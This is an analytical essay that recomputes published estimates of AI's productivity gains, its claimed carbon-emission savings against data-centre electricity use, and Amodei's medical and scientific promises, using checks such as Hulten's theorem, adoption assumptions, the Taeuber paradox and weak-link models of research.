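Tamkin and McCrory (2025), who work for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used records of use instead of trials in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*. For 100,000 conversations, they had Claude estimate how long a professional would need for each task without AI and how long the user had spent with it. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about an hour and a half without AI, and that AI saved about 80% of the time.

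They matched the conversations to a standard American list of job tasks, weighted each task by its share of the country's wages, and assumed no gain for tasks that did not appear. If every American used the AI models of 2025 for those tasks within ten years, labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster, and total factor productivity 1.1 points faster.

That is about 15 times Acemoglu's result. Hulten's theorem uses logarithmic gains, so a task done in a fifth of the time counts as a gain of ln 5, or 1.61. A ten-year gain of 18% then implies that the affected tasks make up roughly 11% of wages. That share is about 2.4 times Acemoglu's 4.6%, and the gain per task is six times his 27%. Most of the difference therefore comes from Claude's estimates of the time it saves.

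The estimate of time saved is the weakest input. The researchers tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, and its estimates tracked those times slightly less well than the developers' own did (a rank correlation of 0.44 against 0.50). But this tested only estimates of how long work takes without AI. Nobody checked how long users spent working with AI, and the conversations don't show the time people spend correcting the output afterwards. Tamkin and McCrory note that earlier trials found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in one case a loss. On the other hand, they assume that models stay at their 2025 level for ten years, which they consider unlikely and which makes the total too low.

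In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations and tested some of the assumptions:

| Assumption | Extra labour productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| As before | 1.8 |
| Reduce each gain by Claude's failure rate | 1.0–1.2 |
| Slow tasks hold back fast ones | 0.7–0.9 |
| Both | 0.6–0.8 |
| Workers shift towards the tasks AI speeds up | 2.2–2.6 |
| Count rarely seen tasks too | about 5 |

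The last row shows how much a technical choice can change the result. The main result ignores tasks that appeared fewer than 200 times in the million conversations. Anthropic says in a footnote that it chose this cutoff because it reproduces the earlier 1.8, so the agreement between the two studies is not evidence that the figure is right. With no cutoff, a task that 15 users brought to Claude is counted as if everyone in the country who does it gained as much as those users.

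The adjustment for failures may be too small. Claude succeeds about two times in three, and Anthropic multiplies each gain by that rate, as if failed attempts took no time. Suppose instead that the user spends a fifth of the normal time trying with AI and, one time in three, then has to do the whole task by hand. The average time is then 0.2 + 0.33, or 53% of normal, and the extra growth falls to about 0.7 percentage points a year. This is a pessimistic case, since people can often salvage part of a bad draft.

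### What a fivefold speed-up is worth

The rows about slow and fast tasks in Anthropic's table concern the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people shift towards work that has become faster. Suppose a teacher can plan lessons in a fifth of the time. At an elasticity of zero, she plans the same lessons and saves the time. At one, she spends as long on planning as before and produces five times as many plans. Above one, she spends more of her week on planning than before. By using logarithms, Tamkin and McCrory assume an elasticity of one. Lesson plans are only useful with a class to teach, so the elasticity for much work is probably lower.

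The choice hardly matters for small savings, but it can more than double the answer for large ones. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) describes an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time for a task by a further 8%. Projecting this forward gives an average productivity boost of 175%. Multiplying that by 19.9% of tasks and a labour share of 57% gives a gain of about 20% over ten years.

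A 175% boost means a task takes 36% of the time it did. The same three inputs then give:

- About 8% if people do the same amount of each task as before.
- About 12% at an elasticity of one.
- About 20% at an elasticity of two.

The published figure is the last of these, so it depends on workers moving strongly towards whatever AI does best. It also leaves out Acemoglu's second input, and so assumes that using AI is profitable wherever it is possible. Using Aghion and Bunel's 50% instead would halve the result.

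### What the formula leaves out

Hulten's theorem measures the gains from doing existing tasks at lower cost. New products and new kinds of jobs have no existing share of GDP to multiply. In the 2000s, the same gap left out the value of free online services. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that Americans had gained about $97 billion of consumer surplus in a year from generative AI, much of it from free tools. That is nearly half the value of Acemoglu's total after ten years, and his method would count almost none of it.

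The formula also treats the gain as happening once, as Rivlin expected of many gains from the internet. But if AI speeds up research, it could raise the growth rate for much longer. Aghion and Bunel say they left this effect out of their numbers, so they describe their 0.68 as a possible lower bound.

The slowest step in research limits how much AI can speed it up. If a project takes four months of analysis and six months of experiments, and AI makes the analysis instant, the project takes six months and research runs 1.7 times as fast. To speed research up much more, AI would have to run the experiments too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews work by economists who disagree about how tight this limit is. Charles Jones expects hard-to-improve steps to hold back the production of ideas, while in a 2026 model growth can still run away if automation advances fast enough.

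Totals can also be too high because they leave out harms and obstacles to growth. Acemoglu warned that some of the new tasks AI creates will be harmful, such as designing systems to manipulate people online. Firms would earn money from these tasks and GDP would rise, but people would be worse off. Aghion and Bunel add that a few large companies control the data and computing power AI needs, which could keep out new competitors and slow growth.

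### Recent estimates side by side

The table puts the main task-based estimates on both measures, using labour shares of 57–60% to convert where the researchers gave only one.

| Estimate for the United States, points a year | Total factor productivity | Labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Anthropic, counting failures and slow tasks | 0.4–0.5 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 0.3–0.7 | 0.5–1.2 |
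| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | 1.2 |
| Tamkin and McCrory | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Aghion and Bunel used inputs for advanced economies in general, so their figure is only loosely American. In a later policy brief, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) reported that estimates in the field ranged from 0.1 to about 1 point of labour productivity. Economists at the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model estimated about 0.15 points a year, near the bottom of that range, even though they assumed that AI could affect 40% of labour income. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London based his estimates on firms' investment in software, data and research instead of on tasks. The abstract of a talk he gave, MS2Discovery's *AI as an innovation*, gives a central estimate of up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

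People who build AI expect far more. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on growth of 10–15% a year, and others on 30% or even 100%. Moll and Imas, both economists, call themselves extremely bullish about what AI can do, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a baseline. American growth has recently been around 2–3%, so even their sceptical forecast implies a larger gain from AI than most of the estimates in the table.

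### The inputs AI has overtaken

AI in late 2026 can do far more than the AI on which the 2023 and 2024 estimates were based. The 19.9% came from judging which tasks a 2023 language model could speed up, and the 27% from trials of chatbots that drafted text and suggested replies. Today's models work as agents that carry out long tasks in software on their own. Moll and Imas point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, as a sign that AI capabilities are already exploding.

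Three of Acemoglu's four inputs are therefore too low. AI can speed up more tasks than he assumed and save more time on each, and as the price of a given ability falls, using it is profitable more often. His discount for hard tasks also needs revising, since agents now finish many of the tasks he had in mind. These advances have not changed labour's share of costs or the amount of work that someone has to do by hand or in person.

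Later sources allow a rough update. Take Penn Wharton's 40% for the tasks AI could affect, Aghion and Bunel's 50% for those where it pays, and a 47% time saving, which is Claude's 80% after the harsh allowance for failures:

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.47 × 0.57 = 5.4% over ten years

That is nearly eight times Acemoglu's figure. All three new inputs come from 2025 or earlier, so they are probably too low as well. But the formula becomes less reliable as the inputs rise, because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes and cannot describe an economy in which AI does most of the work.

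The update also doesn't address how quickly the gains would arrive. American and European factories took about thirty years to get large gains from electricity, because owners first had to replace the central drive shaft and rearrange their machines. Firms using AI similarly have to reorganise around it, and better models don't do that for them.

### What measurements show so far

Trials of single tasks usually find that AI saves time, but people are poor judges of how much. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real tasks, with AI allowed on a random half. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, the results pointed towards a speed-up, but the comparison was not fair because many programmers left out tasks they did not want to do without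 AI.

Companies also show a gap between impressions and results. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, and 80% said it had made them personally more productive. Only 37% credited AI with any effect on operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, and about 6% reported a significant impact worth at least 5% of profit.

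Savings inside departments are more common but mostly small. Respondents reported them most often in supply chain management, where 41% of those whose firms used AI said it had cut costs, most of them by 10% or less. In its 2023 list, McKinsey projected savings of 30–45% in customer service. About a fifth of respondents said the running cost of AI had limited their use of it, which is direct evidence that the share of tasks where AI saves more than it costs is still below 100%.

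Profit is an imperfect measure of what society gains, because competition can lead firms to pass savings on to customers, and a firm can earn more by taking sales from rivals. The 37% is a share of answers, so it could stay flat while the gains at the successful firms grew. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with claims that AI is already adding trillions of dollars a year.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and two colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. American productivity has picked up recently, but they think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI. Adoption is growing fast, yet most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

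They also describe a sharp rise in spending on data centres, which can mislead anyone looking for AI's benefits in GDP. IDC credits AI with keeping economic growth stable over the past two years, especially in the United States and China. Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later gets much use from it, but in a tally of net benefit the construction is a cost.

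The national data can rule out only some of the forecasts. American labour productivity has grown by about 1.8% a year since 2019, but the rate varies widely from year to year. If AI added another 1.8 points a year, the gain would be hard to miss once most firms used AI heavily, which they don't yet. The 0.12 points Acemoglu forecasts could already be in the data but be too small to detect.

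## AI and carbon emissions: savings claimed against electricity used

Forecasts of AI's economic value mostly leave out the electricity it uses. Data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services, used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy. Companies that build data centres often respond to concerns about carbon emissions by estimating that AI helps others save far more than it emits. The best-known estimate of the saving is 5–10% of the world's emissions by 2030.

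### From a consultancy's clients to the whole world

Technology companies made similar claims before AI was the selling point. In 2015 the Global e-Sustainability Initiative (GeSI), an association of technology and telecoms firms, estimated that digital technology could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2030, or about 12 billion tonnes a year. The estimate included savings from smarter grids, buildings, deliveries and farms. Many of those uses now appear in lists of what AI can do, so adding the 5–10% claimed for AI to the 20% would count some savings twice.

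The estimate that AI can cut emissions by 5–10% began with consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Degot, Duranton and colleagues wrote in *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI* (2021) that "in our experience with clients" AI can achieve overall reductions of that size. The article doesn't give the number of clients or a method. The consultants then multiplied the percentages by the world's 53 billion tonnes of emissions and got 2.6 billion to 5.3 billion tonnes "if AI were applied to all emissions". This calculation assumes 100% adoption, and that results from large companies also apply to cattle, cleared forests and household boilers.

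Both worked examples in the article fall below its own range. A steelmaker cut its emissions by 3%, and an oil and gas company by 1% to 1.5%. BCG argued that the steelmaker had already made its plants efficient and that the industry as a whole could save 5–10%, which may be true. But if the two companies were typical, the same multiplication would give savings of 0.5 billion to 1.6 billion tonnes, still assuming full adoption.

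The claim became firmer as others repeated it. The 2021 article gave no year for the emissions saving, but *Accelerating Climate Action with AI* (Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues, 2023) cited it for a saving of 5–10% by 2030 from "currently proven" uses. BCG describes that report as "commissioned by and co-authored with Google". A month later, a commentary in Fortune (2023) introduced the figure with "Research shows" and compared it to the European Union's annual emissions. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) traced the figure to the 2021 article and reported that Google was still using it in April 2025, in policy proposals to the EU.

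In Sustainability ME News' *87% Leaders Believe AI Is Critical in the Fight Against Climate Change*, a BCG partner gave a different version, saying AI could deliver 5–10% "of the required emission reduction". BCG's 2021 article put the required reduction at half of all emissions, so his version comes to about 1.3 billion to 2.6 billion tonnes, half as much as 5–10% of all emissions.

### Wind farms, meat and shared cars

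Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), at the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq, made a more careful estimate in *Green and intelligent*. They criticised the Google and BCG estimate, and a similar one by Microsoft and PwC, because companies that sell AI had produced them without peer review or full details of their methods.

Stern and colleagues looked at three sectors that produce nearly half of global emissions. For each low-carbon product, they graded its price, appeal and availability in 2035, once with AI's help and once without. They then converted the grades into a market share using an S-curve, the pattern in which new products spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The savings are in billions of tonnes a year by 2035:

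| Sector | What AI is supposed to do | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Get up to 20% more output from solar and wind capacity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Raise the market share of alternative proteins from 8–14% to 18–50% | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Increase ride sharing and make electric cars cheaper and easier to charge | 0.5–0.6 |
| Total | | 3.2–5.4 |

The baseline assumes that governments meet their announced climate pledges. This is a demanding test for AI, because it leaves less coal and oil to displace than if governments broke those pledges.

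Nearly all of the range comes from food. In the highest estimate, AI finds better-tasting proteins and lowers the price of alternatives to that of meat and dairy in every category, and the alternatives take 27–50% of the market within about ten years. On the steep part of an S-curve, a slightly better score for taste or price raises market share a lot, so this estimate depends heavily on judgements about products that do not exist yet.

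The power estimate has no range, though it probably should. Forecasting can't increase the wind, but it can reduce the output that grid operators turn away when they have too much. In most large markets, that has been only a few percent of total output, though there will be more to recover as wind and solar grow. If AI raised output by 5% instead of 20% and the saving shrank in proportion, the 1.8 billion tonnes would fall to 0.45 billion, and total savings would be about 1.9 billion to 4.1 billion tonnes.

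Stern and colleagues' total is similar to BCG's 2.6 billion to 5.3 billion tonnes by coincidence, so it doesn't confirm BCG's estimate. BCG applied a single percentage to every source of emissions, while Stern and colleagues found a similar amount in half of them, most of it from two assumptions that BCG didn't make.

### The IEA's estimate from existing uses

The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) takes a narrower approach, considering only uses of AI that already exist. It takes the savings from real cases and estimates the effect if each sector adopted those uses widely. Better control of heating and cooling saves around 10% of a building's energy use, for example, and better routes and driving save 5–10% of a vehicle's. Energy-intensive industries save 2–6%.

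The claimed savings from AI total 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, about 4% of the energy sector's emissions, measured against a baseline of today's policies. The estimate assumes that 50–70% of road freight fleets adopt AI, depending on the country. Assumed adoption is high in aviation and shipping but much lower in homes, which would first need sensors and control systems.

Stern and colleagues describe their total as potential, and the IEA calls its approach exploratory, so neither offers a forecast. The IEA also says that nothing now under way would bring about such wide adoption, and that without it AI's effect could be marginal even in 2035.

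| Estimate | Yearly saving, billion tonnes | Baseline | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | 2.6–5.3 | Emissions at the time | All emissions |
| Stern and colleagues | 3.2–5.4 by 2035 | Governments keep their pledges | Alternative proteins reach 18–50% of the market, and electric cars gain 25–28 percentage points |
| IEA | 1.4 in 2035 | Today's policies | Varies by sector, such as 50–70% of road freight fleets |

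The IEA total leaves out breakthroughs, such as a new battery material discovered with AI, and models have improved greatly since the agency wrote the report, so the potential is probably larger now. But many of the obstacles lie outside the models. Factories and buildings lack sensors, companies hold their data in incompatible systems, and energy firms told the IEA in a later survey that a shortage of digital skills was the biggest barrier. Better AI may ease the skills shortage, since it can do some of the skilled work.

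The two stronger estimates cover mostly different sectors, but adding them to get 4.6 billion to 6.8 billion tonnes would count some savings from cars twice and overstate the savings from electricity. Two-thirds of the IEA's industrial savings come from factories using less power. Each TWh saved avoids about 0.43 million tonnes at the average emissions of the power that data centres used in 2024. If AI also helps to clean up the grid, as Stern and colleagues assume, and that figure falls to 0.3, the same electricity savings avoid 30% less carbon.

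### Who gets the credit for a solar panel

Google's Solar API uses computer vision to map which roofs suit solar panels. In its 2025 environmental report, Google said the tool would help its partners cut 6 million tonnes of emissions through installations in 2024, about 6,000 times the 1,000 tonnes that running it had caused. Joshi found in the footnotes that the 6 million tonnes are all the emissions the panels will avoid, not the extra amount that the tool made possible.

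The right figure depends on how many of those panels people would have installed anyway, since installers can also measure a roof from a ladder or use another company's map. If Google's tool led to 5% of the installations, it saved 300,000 tonnes, which is 300 times its own emissions. It would offset its emissions even if only one installation in 6,000 depended on it. So the tool very probably does more good than harm, but the headline figure of 6 million tonnes greatly exaggerates its effect.

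The panel maker, the installer, the homeowner and the government that subsidised the panels could each claim the same 6 million tonnes that Google claims. Adding the five claims together would give 30 million. National climate pledges also count the panels, so a baseline that includes those pledges already contains many of the savings that companies credit to AI.

Equipment that AI controls raises the same problem. Suppose a building emits 100 tonnes a year. A heat pump cuts that to 40, and AI software that runs the heat pump cuts the remainder by a tenth, to 36. The software saved 4 tonnes, but the company that sells it could advertise that buildings with its software emit 64% less.

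Stern and colleagues credit AI with the electric car sales that cheaper batteries and better-placed chargers would bring. Battery makers and charging companies would have to spend heavily to achieve this, and they could claim the same emissions savings. It is fair to credit AI in full only for the part of the gain that would not have happened without it, and that part can't then be credited to anyone else.

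### What the data centres emit

The IEA's 2026 update projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030. By November 2026 the agency's projection was 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable. Data centres caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, or 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel, and the update projected around 350 million tonnes in 2035. The IEA's estimate of the potential saving from AI, 1.4 billion tonnes, is four times the 2035 figure.

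These figures depend on which power stations supply the extra demand, as did the estimates of deaths prevented by nuclear power. Growth from 485 to 1,000 TWh a year would add about 0.2 billion tonnes of emissions if gas plants generated all the extra electricity, and about 0.5 billion if coal plants did. The coal case would bring total data centre emissions to about 0.7 billion tonnes, half of the IEA's potential saving. In practice, the extra electricity will come from a mixture of sources, including new wind, solar and nuclear power. American developers are also building gas plants on site because grid connections are slow, and the IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of these plants to power data centres by 2030.

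Stern and colleagues estimate data centre emissions at 0.4 billion to 1.6 billion tonnes in 2035. Most of that range is probably too high, because they assumed that electricity would be no cleaner than in 2022. A more realistic figure would strengthen their conclusion that the savings outweigh the emissions.

Counting all data-centre electricity as AI's also overstates how much AI uses, since data centres store files and stream video as well. The IEA's 2025 report attributed only about 15% of their demand to AI, a very uncertain estimate, but AI accounts for most of the growth in demand. The totals leave out some emissions, such as those from making chips and from the concrete and steel in the buildings.

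AI's own electricity use shows how hard it is to turn efficiency into savings. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, because more people used AI and they used it for more energy-intensive tasks. Generating a video or running an agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as producing a short text answer.

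### Oil, growth and other offsets

Electricity use is the easiest source of AI's emissions to measure, but not necessarily the largest. Oil and gas companies use AI to find and extract fuel more cheaply. OGN News' *Digital Transformation* reports an IEA estimate that AI could cut the full cost of a new deepwater project by up to 10%. Stern and colleagues deliberately left out AI's effects on carbon-intensive activities, so their total does not subtract any emissions those effects add.

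In BCG's second example, machinery failures had been reducing the oil and gas company's production, and an AI system that predicted them cut the company's emissions by 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes a year. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If better-run machinery also let the company sell an extra 13,000 barrels a year, burning them would cancel the whole saving if none of them replaced oil from other producers. Some would, since the extra oil would lower the price only slightly, but the rest would add to the total burned.

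The IEA illustrated the effect of cheaper oil with a price fall of $10 a barrel, which would lead people to burn enough extra fuel to match the emissions of 20 million cars. At 2 to 4 tonnes per car, that is 40 million to 80 million tonnes a year, or 3–6% of the agency's estimate of the potential saving. The agency didn't estimate how far AI would lower the price, so the example gives only a sense of scale. It also warned that self-driving cars could draw people away from public transport, which would add to the extra travel described earlier.

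Economic growth could be a larger offset. In 2026 the IEA estimated that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, equal to 3% of what the world's homes, vehicles and businesses consume. It also estimated that faster growth from AI would raise global energy demand by 1–4%. The second percentage is of a larger total, which includes the energy power stations lose as heat. That total is about 650 exajoules, so the extra demand would be roughly 6 to 26 exajoules, or between half and twice the saving.

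Extra economic output needs energy, so an advocate cannot count both the trillions of dollars in an economic forecast and the billions of tonnes of emissions savings in a climate forecast without allowing for that energy. The added emissions depend on how clean the energy is, and the people who get richer do benefit. The IEA expects AI-driven growth to raise energy demand by a smaller percentage than output, because AI mostly helps office work in rich countries, which uses relatively little energy per dollar. It also expects energy policy and technology to affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

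### How well companies support their claims

Joshi also tested the sources behind individual claims. He collected 154 statements that some use of AI reduces emissions, from eight documents, and checked what each one cited:

- Published academic papers: 26%
- Corporate websites and reports: 29%
- News media, non-profits, institutions or unpublished papers: 8%
- Nothing: 36%

When a statement cited several sources, Joshi recorded the strongest. Some references were weaker than they looked. For example, the IEA's 2025 report states that AI can avoid up to half of the waste in construction materials, but when Joshi followed the reference to the website of a company that estimates building costs, he found no evidence for the number.

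Environmental groups commissioned an analyst to write the review, and one of them, Stand.earth, summarised it more strongly than the data allow. Its *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* (2026) calls 74% of the industry's claims "unproven", but that is the share that did not cite a published paper. A company can measure its fuel savings accurately without publishing them in a journal, and a journal article can be wrong. The sample is also narrow. Of the eight documents, four came from Microsoft or its staff, one came from Google, two were chapters of the IEA report, and one was the paper by Stern and colleagues.

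Joshi did not examine the modelling behind the gigatonne totals, so his percentages cannot refute the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes. He argues that they still cast doubt on that figure because the modellers drew on similar examples. That is a reasonable worry about any adoption estimate that scales up company case studies. He also misreports Stern and colleagues as claiming a 36% cut in global emissions. They estimated that AI would move the three sectors 36% of the way from the baseline to an ambitious climate path.

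Joshi's other finding affects the net figure more. Of the 154 claims, 150 concerned what he calls traditional AI, such as forecasting wind output or recognising objects in satellite images. Only four concerned general chatbots, all from a 2023 Microsoft document, and one of those was about programmers writing code faster. Joshi cites scenarios from the equipment maker Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. A power company could keep its wind forecasts even if nobody built another data centre for chatbots, so the savings from forecasting are not a reason to accept the emissions from chatbots.

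The 150-to-4 split is less clear-cut than it looks. Joshi counted as traditional both narrow generative tools, such as models that propose new chemical structures, and 17 claims where the type of AI was unclear. General-purpose models can now also write and run much of the software that he would classify as traditional. A chatbot company could fairly claim some of the resulting savings, but it would have to show which ones people could not have achieved without its model.

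## AI, medicine and science: many large promises resting on one assumption

The IEA's carbon estimate counted only existing uses of AI, but the boldest lists of benefits depend on AI that developers had not yet built. Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what "powerful AI" could do for people in the five to ten years after it arrives, if everything goes right. By powerful AI he meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks on anything a person can do at a computer, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026.

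He grouped the gains into five areas:

- Physical health: prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, at least 95% less cancer, cures for most genetic disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a lifespan of about 150 years.
- Mental health: cures for most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction, and better everyday mood and focus.
- Poverty: perhaps half of the health gains reaching even the poorest countries within five to ten years, and, as a "dream scenario", economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world.
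- Governance: fairer courts, better public services, and information that dictators cannot block.
- Work: lives that still have meaning, supported by some new way of sharing what AI produces.

Amodei's headline figure is a speed, 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He did not add up the promised benefits in dollars or lives.

### Where the tenfold speed-up comes from

Amodei estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A few researchers make these discoveries, often several each, and they could have made many of them earlier. Scientists knew about the bacterial defence system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. He concluded that a shortage of talent limits the rate of discovery,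 and that powerful AI could raise it at least tenfold.

A tenfold rise in major discoveries could make biology much less than ten times faster. Suppose these discoveries supply half of all progress and the other half keeps its old pace. If the two halves add up, biology runs 5.5 times as fast, and ten years bring 55 years of progress. If every advance needs both kinds of work, and each used to take half the time, biology runs only 1.8 times as fast, and ten years bring 18 years of progress. Amodei argues that AI would speed up the other half too, by acting as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them through robots or human assistants.

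Some items on his list would take more than a century at the ordinary pace of progress. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% cut would take about 150 years.

The growth scenario is also too optimistic. Amodei puts income in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000 a person and says that 20% growth would bring it to China's present level in five to ten years. At that rate, income would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so it would take the full ten years. He gets to 20% by adding 10% from better economic decisions, based on East Asia's record, to 10% from the spread of new technology. But East Asian countries grew at 10% partly by adopting technology from abroad, so the sum probably counts some of that gain twice.

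### One condition behind five promises

All five promises need powerful AI that people can control. The table shows what else each one needs.

| Promise | Further conditions | Amodei's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cures for physical disease | Fast trials | His basic prediction |
| Cures for mental illness | Fast trials, except for coaching by AI | About the same |
| Health and growth in poor countries | Fast trials, delivery, capable and willing governments | Optimistic on health, hopeful but not confident on growth |
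| Peace and democracy | Democracies ahead in AI, and political effort | He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour them |
| Work and income | A new way to share what AI produces | No clear answer |

Invented probabilities show how much the common conditions matter. Suppose there is a 70% chance that powerful AI arrives in time, a 90% chance that people keep control of it, a 60% chance that trials are fast and a 50% chance that treatments reach the poor. The chance that the cures arrive is then 38% in rich countries and 19% in poor ones. There is also a 37% chance that AI arrives too late or people lose control of it, in which case none of the five promises comes true, however good the trials and the governments are.

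Some gains on the list don't depend on powerful AI. Deaths from cancer and heart disease were already falling, researchers were already developing single-dose malaria vaccines, and specialised AI had already predicted the shapes of proteins. Amodei writes of compressing the progress that human biologists would have made anyway, so the gain is that cures arrive decades sooner. A tally that assumes death rates would otherwise stay at today's level would overstate that gain.

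Amodei acknowledges that cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, some fields lack data, and chaotic systems are hard to predict. He adds that people can refuse, regulate or mismanage a technology that works. He thinks 100 years of progress in one year is very unlikely, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He calls his list of medical advances a guess without a rigorous method, and ends the essay by saying he doesn't know whether the world he describes is realistic.

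### What a cure adds to life expectancy

Cancer caused nearly 18% of American deaths in the 1970s. Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated*, calculated that ending it would add only 2.265 years, or 3%, to the life expectancy of American men at 1964 death rates. More recent US estimates are about three years.

Keyfitz called the problem the Taeuber paradox, after the demographer Conrad Taeuber. A cure would cut deaths by almost 18% in its first year, but deaths would climb back as the people it saved grew older and died of something else, mostly heart disease. The cure would still do some good, and how much depends on how long those people would live before another cause killed them. In 1930, a 1% cut in deaths from tuberculosis and other infections raised male life expectancy by about 0.045%. By 1964 the same cut raised it by 0.003%, because few young people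 were still dying of these infections.

A rule of thumb comes close to Keyfitz's result. An adult's chance of dying within a year doubles roughly every eight years of age. Halving the death rate at every age therefore gives each adult the risk of someone eight years younger, which adds about eight years of life. If a disease causes a share s of deaths at every age, removing it adds about

Years gained = 8 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − s))

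For 18% this gives 2.3 years. The next table imagines five diseases that each cause 18% of deaths.

| Diseases removed | Years gained together | Sum of the separate gains |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Two | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Three | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| Four | 14.7 | 9.2 |
| Five | 26.6 | 11.5 |

Simple addition overstates the savings from measures that cut the same bill, but it understates the years of life gained by curing several diseases. Someone saved from one of five diseases can still die of the other four, so curing the fifth adds more years once the other four are cured. Beltrán-Sánchez, Preston and Canudas-Romo found a real example. Americans lost more years of life to cancer in 2000 than in 1970, even though cancer death rates had improved, because fewer people were dying of heart disease first.

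The table assumes that the diseases strike independently. Keyfitz thought that people saved from cancer would probably be more prone than average to other illnesses, and he treated his figures as upper limits. He added that if several diseases are different results of ageing, the better target is ageing itself.

This applies even more to Amodei's 150 years. By the rule of thumb, adding 75 years would take more than nine halvings of death rates, a cut of over 99.8% at every age. Slowing ageing is more plausible. If the risk of death doubled every 16 years instead of every eight, adults would have roughly twice as long to live. Amodei calls a second doubling "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, but he acknowledges that much of that rise came from preventing childhood deaths. Medicine can't repeat that gain in countries where few children die.

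### Pricing the end of cancer

The same cure can look small when measured by life expectancy and enormous when measured in money. The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) reports an estimate by Stephen Moore and Tomas Philipson that ending cancer deaths in the United States by 2030 would be worth about $186 trillion over 35 years, preventing 30.7 million deaths and saving 380 million years of life.

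That is about 12 years for each death prevented, close to the 13 that Keyfitz's figures imply, so the tally seems to account for the people saved eventually dying of something else. The total also implies a value of $489,000 for each year of life, which is more open to dispute. At $250,000, a typical American value according to the economist Charles Jones, the total would be $95 trillion.

The baseline probably makes the total too large as well. The forecast averages 877,000 prevented deaths a year, while cancer now kills a little over 600,000 Americans annually. An ageing population could produce that increase, but only if death rates at each age hardly fell. If they kept falling by 2% a year after 2030, a complete cure would prevent roughly 30% fewer deaths. The calculation also assumes a cure, leaving out how likely one is and what it would cost.

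### The steps that AI does not speed up

Economists use the term "weak links" for systems whose worst part limits the whole. A body with several diseases is an example, because a person needs every organ system to work. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, makes this comparison in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), where he applies the idea to Amodei's claim about research.

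In his model, a project consists of many tasks, and progress depends on an average of their speeds that gives extra weight to the slowest. He thinks the harmonic average fits most research. With that average, if a project has two equal tasks that each start at a speed of 1, making one of them infinitely fast raises the average from 1 to only 2.

He assumes that machines and other non-labour inputs take a third of research spending. If all of them became infinitely good at what they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could replace only half of them, because the rest are things like microscopes and buildings, the figure would be 1.44. Larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now:

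| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Fastest possible progress, if AI is infinitely good at its tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| About 53% | 10 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Amodei's tenfold speed-up therefore needs AI to do more than half of what human researchers do, however clever the AI is. If AI did 80% of that work, it would need to be only about ten times as productive at its tasks as today's machines are at theirs. These figures are for a fixed research budget, so higher spending would add to the speed-up.

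The strength of the effect depends on the harmonic average. The evidence for it comes from a study of how team members affect their team's results in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Whether machines limit one another in the same way is less certain. But computers already do calculations in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime, as Benjamin Jones points out, and economics has not advanced in proportion.

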